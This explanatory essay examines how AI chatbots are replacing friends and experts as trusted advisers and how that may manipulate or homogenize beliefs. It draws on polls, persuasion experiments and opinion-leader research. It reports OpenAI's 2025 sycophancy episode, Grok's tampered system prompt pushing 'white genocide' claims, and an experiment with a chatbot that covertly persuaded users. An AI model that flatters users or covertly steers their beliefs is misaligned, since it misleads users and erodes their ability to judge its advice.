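# AI systems as trusted sources in personal networks, and what they may do to beliefs

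## The argument in five premises

Many people now go to AI chatbots for answers, advice and company they once sought from a friend, a relative or a local expert. Researchers in political science, communication and AI safety have begun to study how this affects beliefs. Some worry that chatbot companies could steer people who confide in their chatbots. Others worry that millions of people who consult the same few systems will come to think alike. Still others expect beliefs to improve, because a well-informed chatbot may give better answers than a friend who knows little about the subject.

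Suppose a mother whose son is due for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has heard that it causes autism. The claim is false, but two-thirds of American adults have heard it, according to a May poll by the health policy organization KFF (2026). A few years ago, she would have phoned her sister, who is a nurse. But it is late and her sister is on shift, so she asks an assistant (a general-purpose AI chatbot). It gives her a clear, patient answer, and she never phones her sister. An earlier KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year.

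Whether the mother asks her sister or the assistant, she takes the answer on trust, because she has not read the epidemiological studies and could not easily judge them if she had. Both are trusted intermediaries, meaning that they pass on or explain claims to someone who accepts those claims partly because of their source. Both also belong to her personal network, the people and now AI systems that she regularly talks to and takes advice from. But the assistant advises millions of people, while her sister advises a handful. The assistant's provider, the company that trains or runs it, can also change its answers about vaccines more or less by editing a paragraph of text, and nobody can change her sister's views that way.

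The argument that such substitutions put beliefs at risk has five premises:

1. People accept many claims because a trusted source vouches for them.
2. AI systems are taking the place of such sources.
3. Users trust these systems in a way that makes them accept claims.
4. What the systems say can lean against the user's interest, by design or by accident.
5. A few systems serve so many people that they share any slant or error.

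Premise 1, the oldest, underlies the two-step flow, a 1940s hypothesis that media content reaches most people through acquaintances whose views they tend to adopt, rather than directly. Premise 2 requires that the assistant replace human advisers, which is a stronger claim than that people use it. A woman who asks the assistant and then phones her sister has gained an adviser without losing one, and the sister can still catch a bad answer. The evidence on health advice is mixed. Fierce Healthcare reported in *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* that about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed it up with a professional, which suggests that more than half did. Premise 3 requires that users trust the assistant, and satisfaction alone doesn't show that. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that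 nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. But people can find an answer helpful and still doubt it, and they can act on it without trusting its source, which is reliance rather than trust.

### Two risks from one set of premises

Premises 1 to 4 together imply a risk of manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. If the mother believes the assistant as readily as she would have believed her sister, and someone has deliberately biased its answers, she will probably adopt that bias without much resistance. An accidental bias can do her the same harm, even though nobody is manipulating her. It also isn't always clear where fair persuasion ends and manipulation begins. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, gives the selective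 use of facts as a case where there may be no bright line.

That reasoning also applies when there are many systems. There could be ten thousand small companion apps (chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support), each with a different owner promoting a different product or cause. Every user would then face manipulation, but beliefs across the population might well become more varied.

Premises 1 to 3 and premise 5 together lead to the other risk, belief homogenization, which is a fall in the variety of beliefs across people. This can happen without anyone deliberately introducing bias. If one honest assistant gives every parent the same sensible advice about bedtimes, the range of opinions about bedtimes will probably narrow. Whether that is a loss depends on the question. On whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, a narrower range would be a gain, because one of the two positions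 is false.

The danger is easier to see with errors. If 1,000 parents each ask a different relative, and each relative independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 parents will come away with a false belief, and the number will rarely exceed 130. If all 1,000 instead ask one assistant that is wrong just as often and gives everyone the same answer, it will mislead all of them on about one question in ten and none of them on the rest. The average is still 100 parents per question, but when the assistant is wrong, none of the parents has the right answer to correct the others. Real relatives also make correlated mistakes, since they read the same newspapers, so the actual difference is smaller than in this example.

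Premises 1 to 3 support the optimists' case equally well. If the assistant is more accurate than the source it displaces, trust in it spreads more accurate beliefs, so the effect depends heavily on what that source was. KFF found that 46% of adults without a health care provider they trusted thought it probably or definitely true that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of those with a trusted provider. A mother whose sister is a nurse has more to lose from switching to an assistant than one who would otherwise rely on a cousin's social media posts.

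### Barnes's companion bot and assistant bot

Beth Barnes set out a version of this argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay that appeared a year before ChatGPT and draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. Barnes noted that political canvassing seems to have small effects, if any, and that she knew of no cheap, scalable way to change people's minds in a short encounter. She thought friends and partners probably influence views much more, although she conceded that good data are hard to get. Her explanation was that persuasion is limited by how much time someone can spend with each person. A canvasser has only a few minutes with a voter, while a spouse has years, and no campaign can give every voter that much individual attention. An AI system could, so it might change opinions a lot even if it were no better at arguing than a person.

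She described two forms this could take. The companion bot is a persona made for one individual, who can talk to it without limit. After some months, about half of the people offered one have formed an emotional bond with it. It then affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, but whoever runs it fully controls which opinions it conveys. The assistant bot gains similar influence without romance. It gives correct and relevant answers on everyday matters that users can check, so about half of them come to expect it to be more reliable than their human friends on matters they cannot check. They let it filter their news, and they find it hard to leave the product.

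Barnes gave each bot a 30% chance of being technically feasible at least a year before AI systems become capable of long-range strategic planning, given something like $100 million of effort on top of general progress. After that point, she expected other dangers to far outweigh this one. She gave a 15% chance to a stronger scenario, in which people come to trust an AI above other sources even after a warning that it may be lying. She called these "very made-up numbers" and guessed that the whole threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

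Barnes's reasons for doubt deserve as much attention as the scenarios. Evolution should have left people fairly hard to manipulate, because those who were easy to fool would have been at a disadvantage. Deliberate attempts at extreme persuasion, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, achieved little. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, fewer than one would expect if brief exposure to the right message could convert people. It is also hard to train a system for lasting influence, because a developer can easily ask people what they think straight after a conversation, but their answers are a poor guide to what they will believe and do months later. Barnes also noted that past alarms about the decline of public reasoning had mostly been wrong.

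Her version covers premises 1 to 4 more fully than premise 5. It includes the accidental route in premise 4, in which systems that learn from customer feedback will tend to tell people what they want to hear. But the bad outcomes she feared were stable authoritarianism and a society of sealed-off ideological camps that drift apart while people within each camp agree. One reader replied below the essay that the bots were not necessary, since cheaper censorship and better-tailored propaganda would be dangerous enough. That may be right, but it is an argument about mass media, not personal networks.

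### What a provider can change

Premise 4 depends on how a chatbot comes to give one answer rather than another. A provider first trains a model on an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and its command of language. Post-training then makes the model behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage. The company fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it answer prompts, rates the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

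A slant can enter here without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI made several changes, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

The system prompt is a much quicker tool. It is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and users usually can't see it. When OpenAI decided to undo the April update, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, while the full return to the older model took about 24 hours. A few weeks later Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's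 statistics. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, according to its statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). It promised to publish its system prompts from then on, as heise online reported in *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The slant was so clumsy that users spotted it the same day, so we can infer little from this case about how long a subtle one would go unnoticed.

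A product's memory stores details from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. This gives the assistant some knowledge of the family and its worries, which the sister also has.

Only the provider controls a model's training and post-training. It also writes the system prompt for its own products, while a developer who builds an app on the model, such as a companion app, can add its own instructions. Users choose what to ask and can usually set some standing preferences. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from the company, developers and users in case they conflict. In it, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover apps that others build on its models.

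### How to read the evidence

In the same May poll, KFF found that 35% of adults who used AI for health advice at least weekly thought it probably or definitely true that MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism. Among adults who never used AI for this, the figure was 20%. The gap remained after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and party. A survey of this kind cannot show whether chatbots spread the myth or whether people who distrust doctors are more inclined both to believe it and to ask a chatbot.

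If people are randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot or not, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including their distrust of doctors, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the treatment. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents to four groups. The first received nothing, the second read official leaflets about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, and the other two spent at least three minutes with a chatbot instructed to encourage vaccination, in either its default style or a chattier one. The parents then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to have their child vaccinated within a year.

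The default chatbot raised that rating by 0.48 standard deviations compared with no message. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and researchers use it to compare studies with different scales. In points, the increase was probably 12 or fewer. Multiplying 0.48 by the standard deviation of the parents' initial ratings, about 34 points, gives 16, but this is too high because Sehgal and colleagues divided by the smaller spread that remained after accounting for each parent's initial rating.

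The choice of comparison matters at least as much as the unit. The chatbot looks impressive compared with nothing, but the leaflets achieved 0.53, and only they still had a detectable effect after 45 days, of 0.17. Dropout can also reduce the benefit of random assignment. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents started the second survey but left before giving a rating, against 11 in the group that received nothing and 9 in the leaflet group. If the chatbot put off the most sceptical parents, the results would overstate how persuasive it was. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing ratings statistically, which helps only to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

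Political studies often report percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise in support from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reported their results in several units. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. Over eight weeks, one version covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

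| | Standard deviations | Points on a five-point scale | Percentage points in a hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 |

The figures in these columns can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A percentage-point figure counts only the people who cross the line between supporting and not supporting, so it depends on how many started near that line. If opinions followed a bell curve centred on the line, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move about 14% of people across it. Here the figure was 21%, partly because the vote rests on one question and the first two columns on an average of three. The estimate of one percentage point for covert persuasion is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from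 −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero.

The 0.034 average covers everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including the four in ten who never saw it mention basic income. By contrast, the researchers arranged the open conversation. An experiment like that measures the effect of a persuasive conversation once it happens. As Velez and colleagues point out, how often such conversations happen in ordinary use has to be measured separately.

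## Opinion leaders and why their word is taken

### Erie County and Decatur

Research on opinion leaders began with a 1940 study of how a presidential campaign changes people's votes. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, social scientists at Columbia University, ran it in Erie County, Ohio, with 15 local interviewers and a sample of 2,400 voters, according to Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and ‘40s (A Sampling)*. A cross-section of voters gave interviews every month for the six months before the election and once more after it, according to Lingua Franca's *Do the People Choose?*. Because they went back to the same people, the researchers could notice a change of mind within weeks and ask what had caused it.

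Few voters changed sides, and those who wavered often mentioned other people rather than the radio or newspapers. The researchers also asked respondents whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked for their advice on a political question. Those who said yes became known as opinion leaders, people whose everyday contacts tend to adopt their views on a subject. They came from every social class and followed the campaign more closely than their neighbours did. In *His Master's Voice*, Elihu Katz (2022), who later worked with Lazarsfeld, traced the two-step flow to a suspicion that opinion leaders were better informed about political coverage than the people they influenced. If so, the media might reach most voters through these leaders.

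The Erie County study could not settle the matter because its interviewers had not spoken to both people in a conversation. Lazarsfeld's group tried to do this in Decatur, Illinois, where the sociologist C. Wright Mills ran the fieldwork in the summer of 1945. Interviewers asked more than 700 women about groceries, fashion, films and public affairs. When a woman said that someone had influenced her, or that she had influenced someone, they tried to find that person and check the story. Mills worried that "figures can go screwy". The full results did not appear until Katz and Lazarsfeld's *Personal Influence* (1955).

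In Decatur, someone whose opinion counted on one subject was not especially likely to be consulted on another. Young women gave advice on fashion, and wives with large families gave it on groceries. On public affairs, women often named their husbands or other men as advisers. A woman who wanted good advice on all four subjects therefore needed several advisers, whereas an AI assistant will answer questions on all of them.

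Katz then reviewed this work and several later studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957). He judged that the hypothesis had largely held up, with considerable refinement, and he traced a leader's influence to who one is, what one knows and whom one knows. The first means the leader embodies values the follower shares or admires. The second is competence in the subject. The third is a useful position among other people, including contacts outside the group who bring in news the group would otherwise miss. The nurse whose sister is worried about the MMR vaccine does well on all three. She has a manner with children that her sister respects, she knows about vaccines, and she works alongside doctors and still comes to family dinners.

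Katz also thought that personal ties, besides carrying information, provide support and put pressure on people to think as their group does. A mother may accept her sister's view partly to avoid an argument, which has nothing to do with how good the sister's evidence is.

### What two steps leave out

Much news needs no intermediary. *Parasocial Opinion Leadership* (Stehr, Rössler and colleagues, 2015) cites research from 1960 in which major news reached people directly through the media, and later work with the same result for people with little interest in a subject. Opinion leaders both relay news and evaluate it. Television, and later phones, have made the relaying mostly unnecessary, but people can still want help with the evaluation. A parent who learns of a measles outbreak from an alert, for example, may still ask her sister whether to worry.

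Leaders also take advice. In a 1965 study that Stehr and colleagues describe, people switched between leading and following depending on the situation. Katz had concluded by 1957 that leaders were influenced mainly by other people, despite all their reading and listening. Word of mouth often travels further than two steps. When Jacqueline Johnson Brown and Peter Reingen traced recommendations in a small population in 1987, 90% of the chains went beyond one step and 38% involved at least four people.

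The weakest part of the early research is its reliance on self-report. People who say that others often ask for their advice may be boasting, and people who say that a friend changed their mind may have forgotten the article that did it. Even a conversation they remember correctly may not have changed anyone's mind, because friends tend to be alike and may come to the same view separately, for the same reasons. Katz eventually argued for retiring the concept of opinion leaders because they are so hard to identify.

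The sociologist Todd Gitlin went further in *Media Sociology* (1978). He wrote that most attempts to replicate the two-step flow had contradicted or severely qualified it, and that the Decatur results did not properly support the theory built on them. The women in Decatur recalled no conversation behind more than half of their changes of opinion on public affairs. Gitlin also objected that the Columbia researchers had looked only for quick changes, such as a new brand of coffee or a new view of a candidate. They had admitted in footnotes that the media's slower effects might be much larger, but their followers mostly forgot this.

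Gitlin's main complaint was about power. The Columbia school had treated a broadcaster's influence and a neighbour's as amounts of the same thing that could be measured and compared. Gitlin thought they were different in kind, since a broadcaster helps decide what counts as normal or as a political issue in the first place. An AI assistant combines the two kinds of influence, because it talks with one person at a time, as a neighbour does, but the company that owns it can decide how it treats a subject for everyone.

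### A critical mass of easily influenced people

Even if some people influence many more acquaintances than others, they don't necessarily control what a whole society comes to believe. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) used computer simulations to see when they would.

One model of how new ideas and products spread simulates 10,000 people, each linked at random to a few others. Everyone starts without the idea or product, and each person has a threshold, the share of their contacts who must adopt it before they will. In the main simulations, the average threshold was 18%. A person with that threshold and five contacts adopts as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. With six contacts, one adopter is only 17%, so the person waits for a second. People with many contacts are therefore harder to persuade in this model, as well as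 more influential.

Watts and Dodds then made one randomly chosen person adopt. That person might convert a contact or two, who might convert others, until no one else reached their threshold. After many repetitions with fresh populations, the researchers compared the cascades started by an average person with those started by one of the most influential 10%.

How far an idea spread depended mostly on how many contacts people had. If they had very few, there were soon no new people for the idea to reach. If they had very many, a single adopter was too small a share of anyone's contacts to convert them. An idea could reach more than 1,000 people only when the number of contacts was between these extremes, and then almost anyone could start a large cascade. A large cascade required a critical mass of people whom a single contact could convert and who were connected closely enough to pass the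 idea on to one another. Once they had adopted it, most of the others followed.

Influentials started somewhat larger cascades than average, though rarely in proportion to their number of contacts. When the average person influenced three others, an influential person influenced about six, but their cascades were almost the same size. Watts and Dodds compare a cascade to a forest fire, whose size depends on wind, heat and dry wood rather than on any special quality of the spark.

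They also changed the assumptions in ways that might have helped the influentials:

| Change to the model | What happened to the influentials' advantage |
|---|---|
| A few people influence far more contacts than before, up to 119 instead of 12 | It grew, and where large cascades were only just possible theirs were over ten times the average size. But cascades in general became less successful. |
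| People belong to groups and have many of their contacts there | It mostly shrank. In close-knit groups, influentials sometimes started smaller cascades than average people. |
| Ideas spread like an infection, with a separate chance of transmission at each contact | They still started slightly larger cascades, but never in proportion to their number of contacts. |

These results come from models, so they don't show that opinion leaders are unimportant in real life. Watts and Dodds present them as a reason to state the assumptions behind claims about influentials more carefully. The 10% cut-off is arbitrary, although other values gave similar results, and the researchers had little evidence about what real networks of influence look like. But the simulations do undermine the common inference that, because some people sway their friends, a campaign that wins those people over will win the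 country.

Watts and Dodds left out anything like an AI assistant. They excluded media figures such as Oprah Winfrey, because celebrities' influence does not depend on personal contact, and they knew of no study showing that anyone had directly influenced more than 100 people. An assistant can hold private conversations with millions, so it can reach them without ideas having to spread from person to person. The finding that ordinary people spread ideas about as well as influentials therefore offers little reassurance about assistants.

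Their threshold rule does show why it matters whether an assistant joins a person's other advisers or replaces them. Suppose a woman with a threshold of 18% consults nine friends and adds an assistant. As one of ten advisers, the assistant cannot convince her alone. If she gradually stops consulting all but four of her friends, it becomes one of five and can convince her alone, even though it is no more persuasive than before. The example unrealistically treats every adviser as equally trusted. Models in which people average the opinions around them can give some advisers more weight.

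### Field experiments with friends and local leaders

To find out whether friends change one another's behaviour, researchers need to randomly assign who hears from a friend. This is awkward to arrange because if volunteers text a random selection of their contacts, some messages will go to former boyfriends and bosses and will read like spam.

Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, analysed an experiment by Outvote, an app that helps people remind their friends to vote. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, users chose which contacts to text, and the app put them in a queue. If a queue held at least five contacts, the app secretly skipped each one with a probability of 5%. Around 5,000 users queued 500,000 contacts and sent about 132,000 messages. Because the skipping was random, the skipped contacts could serve as a comparison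 group.

The design avoided interrupting users, but it made the results harder to analyze. Many users gave up before the end of a long queue, so only 29% of the contacts who should have received a message did. Some users noticed that a friend was missing and added them again, so 13% of the skipped contacts got a message anyway. Matching contacts to voting records was also unreliable. If a phone listed a contact only as "Alice", the app had to find her in the public voter rolls from a first name and a number, and wrong matches make a real effect look smaller.

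Schein and colleagues therefore concentrated on 27,464 people whom a second company had matched to the same voting record and who were among the first 103 in their queue. They chose that cut-off because they calculated it would give the most precise estimate. In this group, 78.9% of the people the app had not skipped voted, compared with 75.9% of those it had skipped, a difference of 3.0 percentage points. But being skipped changed whether a person got a message for only about a quarter of the group. If the whole difference came from that quarter, the effect of a message on them was about four times as large, or 11.9 points. Adjusting for age, past voting and other characteristics reduced this estimate to 8.3 points.

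The estimated effect of a friend's text would be one of the largest in research on voter turnout. *Friend-to-Friend Texting Increases Voter Turnout* (Schein, 2020) puts the effect of door-to-door canvassing at around 6 percentage points and that of mass texting at about half a point. However, this is a single study, and the 95% confidence interval for friends' texts runs from 1.2 to 15.3 points, largely because the comparison group had only 1,454 people. The study is much stronger evidence that a friend's text increases turnout than it is for any particular size of effect.

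The experiment can't show whether people listened because the messages came from friends, since nobody in it received the same text from a stranger. Comparing its results with those of mass texting means comparing different studies, with different voters and elections. A personal touch in the wording can't have been the reason, since about 98% of the messages were the app's standard texts or minor variants. Schein and colleagues suggest that personal contact, an existing relationship and social pressure may each contribute. An example of social pressure is that a person may vote because a friend will ask about it afterwards.

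Voting also differs from changing one's mind. All of these people had registered, and most probably already thought they ought to vote. A reminder could get them to the polls without changing their beliefs. About 88% of the messages came from non-partisan campaigns, and the voting records show who voted but not for whom. A friend who can get someone to vote may be much less successful at convincing them that a vaccine is safe.

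Health researchers have tested that question a little more directly by recruiting leaders whom local people pick out. In a study published in 1991, Jeffrey Kelly and colleagues asked bartenders in the gay bars of a small American city to identify popular customers, then trained these men to recommend safer sex to their friends. The share of men in the city who had recently had unprotected anal sex fell by about a quarter, with little change in two comparison cities. But a much larger trial of the same approach in China, India, Peru, Russia and Zimbabwe, published in 2010, found no advantage over comparison communities. Risky behaviour fell in both groups, and the comparison communities had also received education and testing, which may have been hard to improve on.

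A 2019 review by Gerd Flodgren and colleagues combined trials in which respected clinicians encouraged their peers to follow medical evidence. Compliance typically rose by about 11 percentage points, although the results varied widely. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues ran an experiment in about 500 villages in the Indian state of Haryana. In some villages they told randomly chosen people about monthly vaccination camps, and in others they told people whom the villagers had named as good at spreading news. About 22% more children were vaccinated each month in the villages where they told the nominees.

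This last result is a useful corrective to the simulations, since it did matter who heard first. It also shows that premise 1 is often stated too loosely. The villagers had named good talkers, who may not have been the people whose judgement they trusted most, and the message was partly practical, about when and where to go. Field experiments give good reason to think that familiar people can change what others do, but less reason to think that this happens because others defer to their judgement on disputed facts.

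### Checking the speaker and the claim

If people believed whatever their friends told them, their friends would have reason to exploit them. Dan Sperber and colleagues address this problem in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They argue that communication can last only if listeners benefit from it on average, and that humans have therefore evolved ways of checking what they hear. People assess the source by judging whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. They assess the content by comparing it with what they already believe and weighing the reasons offered for it. People can be vigilant in this way and still trust others. A pedestrian on a crowded street, for example, trusts strangers not to bump into her but still notices a man who is staring at his phone.

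Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has since used this idea to argue that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he points out that propaganda and political advertising mostly fail to convert people who disagree. When people do accept a wild rumour, they often do little about it, which suggests that they don't believe it the way they believe a stove is hot. In experiments on advice, people generally give their own first estimate more weight than an adviser's, even when they would do better to average the two. On this view, the usual mistake is to trust too little. Barnes's argument that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate rests on much the same reasoning.

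One difficulty is that people are bad at spotting lies. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found that people told lies from truths only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Mercier answers that people in these experiments have to judge strangers by their manner, whereas in ordinary life they rely on what they know about a speaker's interests and on whether the story makes sense. That seems right as far as it goes, but it also means that vigilance works best among people who know one another and on subjects they know something about.

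CBS's October 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds* shows what can happen when those conditions don't hold. The play, about a Martian invasion, was partly in the form of news bulletins. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, describe how the psychologist Hadley Cantril and colleagues studied the audience. In one survey, 28% of listeners said they had taken it for news. Some of these became suspicious, for example because characters travelled 20 miles in a couple of minutes. Others looked up the programme in the newspaper. But some listeners checked and drew the wrong conclusion, including one who saw an empty street and decided that the roads must be blocked.

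Cantril's interviewers found most of the frightened listeners through their own enquiries, so we cannot use the interviews to estimate how common each reaction was. Historians have since doubted that there was a mass panic. Still, almost all the frightened people they interviewed spoke of their great confidence in radio, which had recently kept them informed about a war crisis in Europe, and several mentioned the astronomers and officials who seemed to be speaking. These listeners had judged the source by its record and apparent expertise, much as Sperber and colleagues would expect, but they extended that trust to a case where it did not apply.

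A mother who asks an assistant about a vaccine could make the same mistake. She may have checked dozens of its answers about recipes and school forms and found them correct, which gives her some reason to trust it, but she has no comparable record of its answers on immunology. She also cannot check the content well, because she has few beliefs about the subject for a false answer to contradict. Vigilance protects people better against claims they already strongly disbelieve, so it will probably do more to stop a chatbot from converting committed voters than to stop it from misleading people on questions they have never considered.

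### Could an assistant be an opinion leader?

Amelia Burke-Garcia, a health communication researcher, and Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician, think an AI system could be an opinion leader and would like to build one. Their 2024 paper, *Scaling the Idea of Opinion Leadership to Address Health Misinformation*, begins with social media influencers, who they believe have taken over the role of opinion leaders. Followers find influencers credible and feel close to them, even when an influencer has millions of followers. The two researchers propose a "Health Communication AI" that would combine influencers' authenticity with accurate medical knowledge and answer everyone at once, which human health workers cannot do. It would also adapt to different cultures and histories, since a community that doctors have mistreated may have good reasons to distrust medical advice.

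Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks cite a Google experiment as evidence that such a system could win people's confidence. In it, a language model held medical consultations in text, and specialist doctors and actors who played the patients rated it above primary care doctors for empathy, honesty and accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can come across as a good adviser, but it doesn't show that patients would change a belief on its advice, and actors have no illness to worry about. In the trial on HPV vaccination by Sehgal and colleagues, official leaflets raised parents' intentions at least as much as a chatbot did, so the advantage of a personal conversation is still unproven. Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks themselves call for pilot studies. Their shorter version of the argument, *Introducing “Health Communication AI”*, cites the troubled launch of the World Health Organization's health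 chatbot as a reason for rigorous testing first.

The comparison with influencers raises the question of what kind of opinion leader an AI system would be. *Revisiting opinion leadership in the digital realm* (Harff, Stehr and Schmuck, 2025) sorts human opinion leaders by their status and by how personal their communication is. Status depends on how large a leader's network is and who built it. Communication is more personal when leaders reveal more about themselves and respond more to their followers. This gives three types. Traditional leaders, such as friends, have small networks of their own and talk with people individually. Distant mass leaders, such as television presenters and film stars, owe their audience to an industry and seldom reply. Influencers fall in between, because they have built a large audience themselves and share their lives with it, answer comments and take suggestions.

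Harff and colleagues expect people to be more open to influence from leaders who seem close to them in both respects. They say their assumptions come mainly from qualitative research and need quantitative tests. Field experiments with social media creators have begun to provide some. They also note that their scheme can include virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters such as Lil Miquela.

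An AI assistant resembles a film star in some ways and a friend in others. A company built its audience, as with a film star, but it replies to every message at any hour, which few friends do. People hardly ever have both traits. The assistant also has no life of its own to reveal, although an AI companion can have an invented one. If people listen because of personal attention, an assistant could have a friend's influence over a film star's audience, but it may have much less if they listen because of shared circumstances.

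Of the traits that make someone an opinion leader, an assistant most clearly has knowledge. It can explain how a vaccine works, translate a leaflet, discuss a relative's objection and keep answering questions. But its breadth may cause trouble. The women in Decatur went to different people about fashion and about politics, which limited the damage any one adviser could do. Someone who takes every question to the same assistant loses that protection, and may not notice when a question is beyond its competence.

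An AI system's track record is less informative than a person's. A nurse who was right about an ear infection last year is still the same nurse, but a provider can replace a model or rewrite its instructions overnight. The user's experience is then partly with a system that no longer exists. The record is still worth something, because most updates probably improve the answers, but the user often won't know that anything has changed.

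People have a sensible reason to listen to those who resemble them, since what worked for a neighbour with the same income and a child of the same age may well work for them. An AI companion can claim to be a tired mother from Ohio, and the claim may make it more likeable, but it has no child and so no experience of raising one for the user to learn from. An assistant that makes no such claim still reflects some values, and its provider has shaped them more than the user's community has.

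An AI assistant's social position is unlike that of any leader in Katz's account. It has access to a lot of information from outside a family or town, which is part of what made his leaders useful, but it doesn't belong to any group there. It has no information about what the other parents at the nursery have decided unless someone provides it, and it won't be at the next family dinner. If friends' texts got people to vote partly because the friends might ask about it later, an assistant that sent the same reminder wouldn't put that pressure on them. But a campaign that relies on friends can reach only voters who know one of its volunteers, as Schein points out, while an assistant is already on the phones of people no volunteer knows.

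The mother can also hold her sister to account. She can ask where the advice came from, remember it if it proves wrong and tell the rest of the family. The sister also has a stake in the child, who is her nephew. She may still be wrong, but the mother knows she has a reason to be careful and to admit when she is unsure. An assistant has no such stake. Its provider has a reputation to protect and may face lawsuits, so it has good reason to prevent common or scandalous errors, but much less reason to worry about one bad answer to one mother, who may never find out that it was wrong.

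## Which places in a personal network AI now fills

Premise 2 is that AI systems are taking the place of trusted people. They could fill three roles. An adviser answers the user's own questions. A filter selects or summarises the news and messages that reach the user. A go-between drafts what people say to one another, or interprets what they meant. Surveys measure the adviser role best, because people usually know when they have asked a chatbot for advice but may not know when one has shortened or written a friend's message.

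### Adviser, filter and go-between

Even a plain request for advice can be hard to classify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed a ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, whom to vote for. Claude declined at first. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups, and Claude gave her links to voter guides. If she voted as a guide recommended, her adviser was arguably the group that wrote it. But Claude had picked the guides, so it could have affected her vote as a filter without recommending any candidate.

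A filter can do harm without stating anything false. Suppose the nurse sends her sister a long message explaining that the MMR vaccine is safe and doesn't cause autism. Near the end, she adds that the boy has just finished a long course of steroid tablets, so his mother should ask the doctor whether to wait. The mother's phone condenses this to "Says the vaccine is safe and doesn't cause autism." The summary is accurate but leaves out her sister's one doubt. The mother is unlikely to question it, because she thinks she is relying only on her sister's word.

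In another version, the mother asks an assistant about the vaccine and then texts her sister for a second opinion. The sister is tired after her shift, so she has an assistant draft a reply, reads it quickly and sends it. The mother now thinks two sources agree, although both answers may have come from the same model. The second answer still has some value, since a nurse would probably notice a dangerous mistake, but she is less likely to add the point about the steroids if the draft doesn't mention them. Drafts may also change the sender's views, a possibility researchers have tested with deliberately slanted writing assistants.

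An AI go-between that interprets other people for a user usually gets only the user's side. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, quotes a user who told ChatGPT about a recurring argument with a boyfriend. "I never vent to my friends about this," the user wrote, adding that the AI "validates my feelings with reasoning." A friend who knew the boyfriend might have taken his side. Another respondent had asked a chatbot how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson, which may well have led grandparent and grandson to talk more.

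### Companionship and personal advice

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported in November that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About twice as many had asked AI for advice as had used it as a companion, so a study of companion apps alone would miss much of the advice-seeking.

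These figures include people who seldom use AI. Only about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half of those in the first three countries had used it no more than a few times in the past month. Among users with an AI companion, almost half in Australia rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% did in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common.

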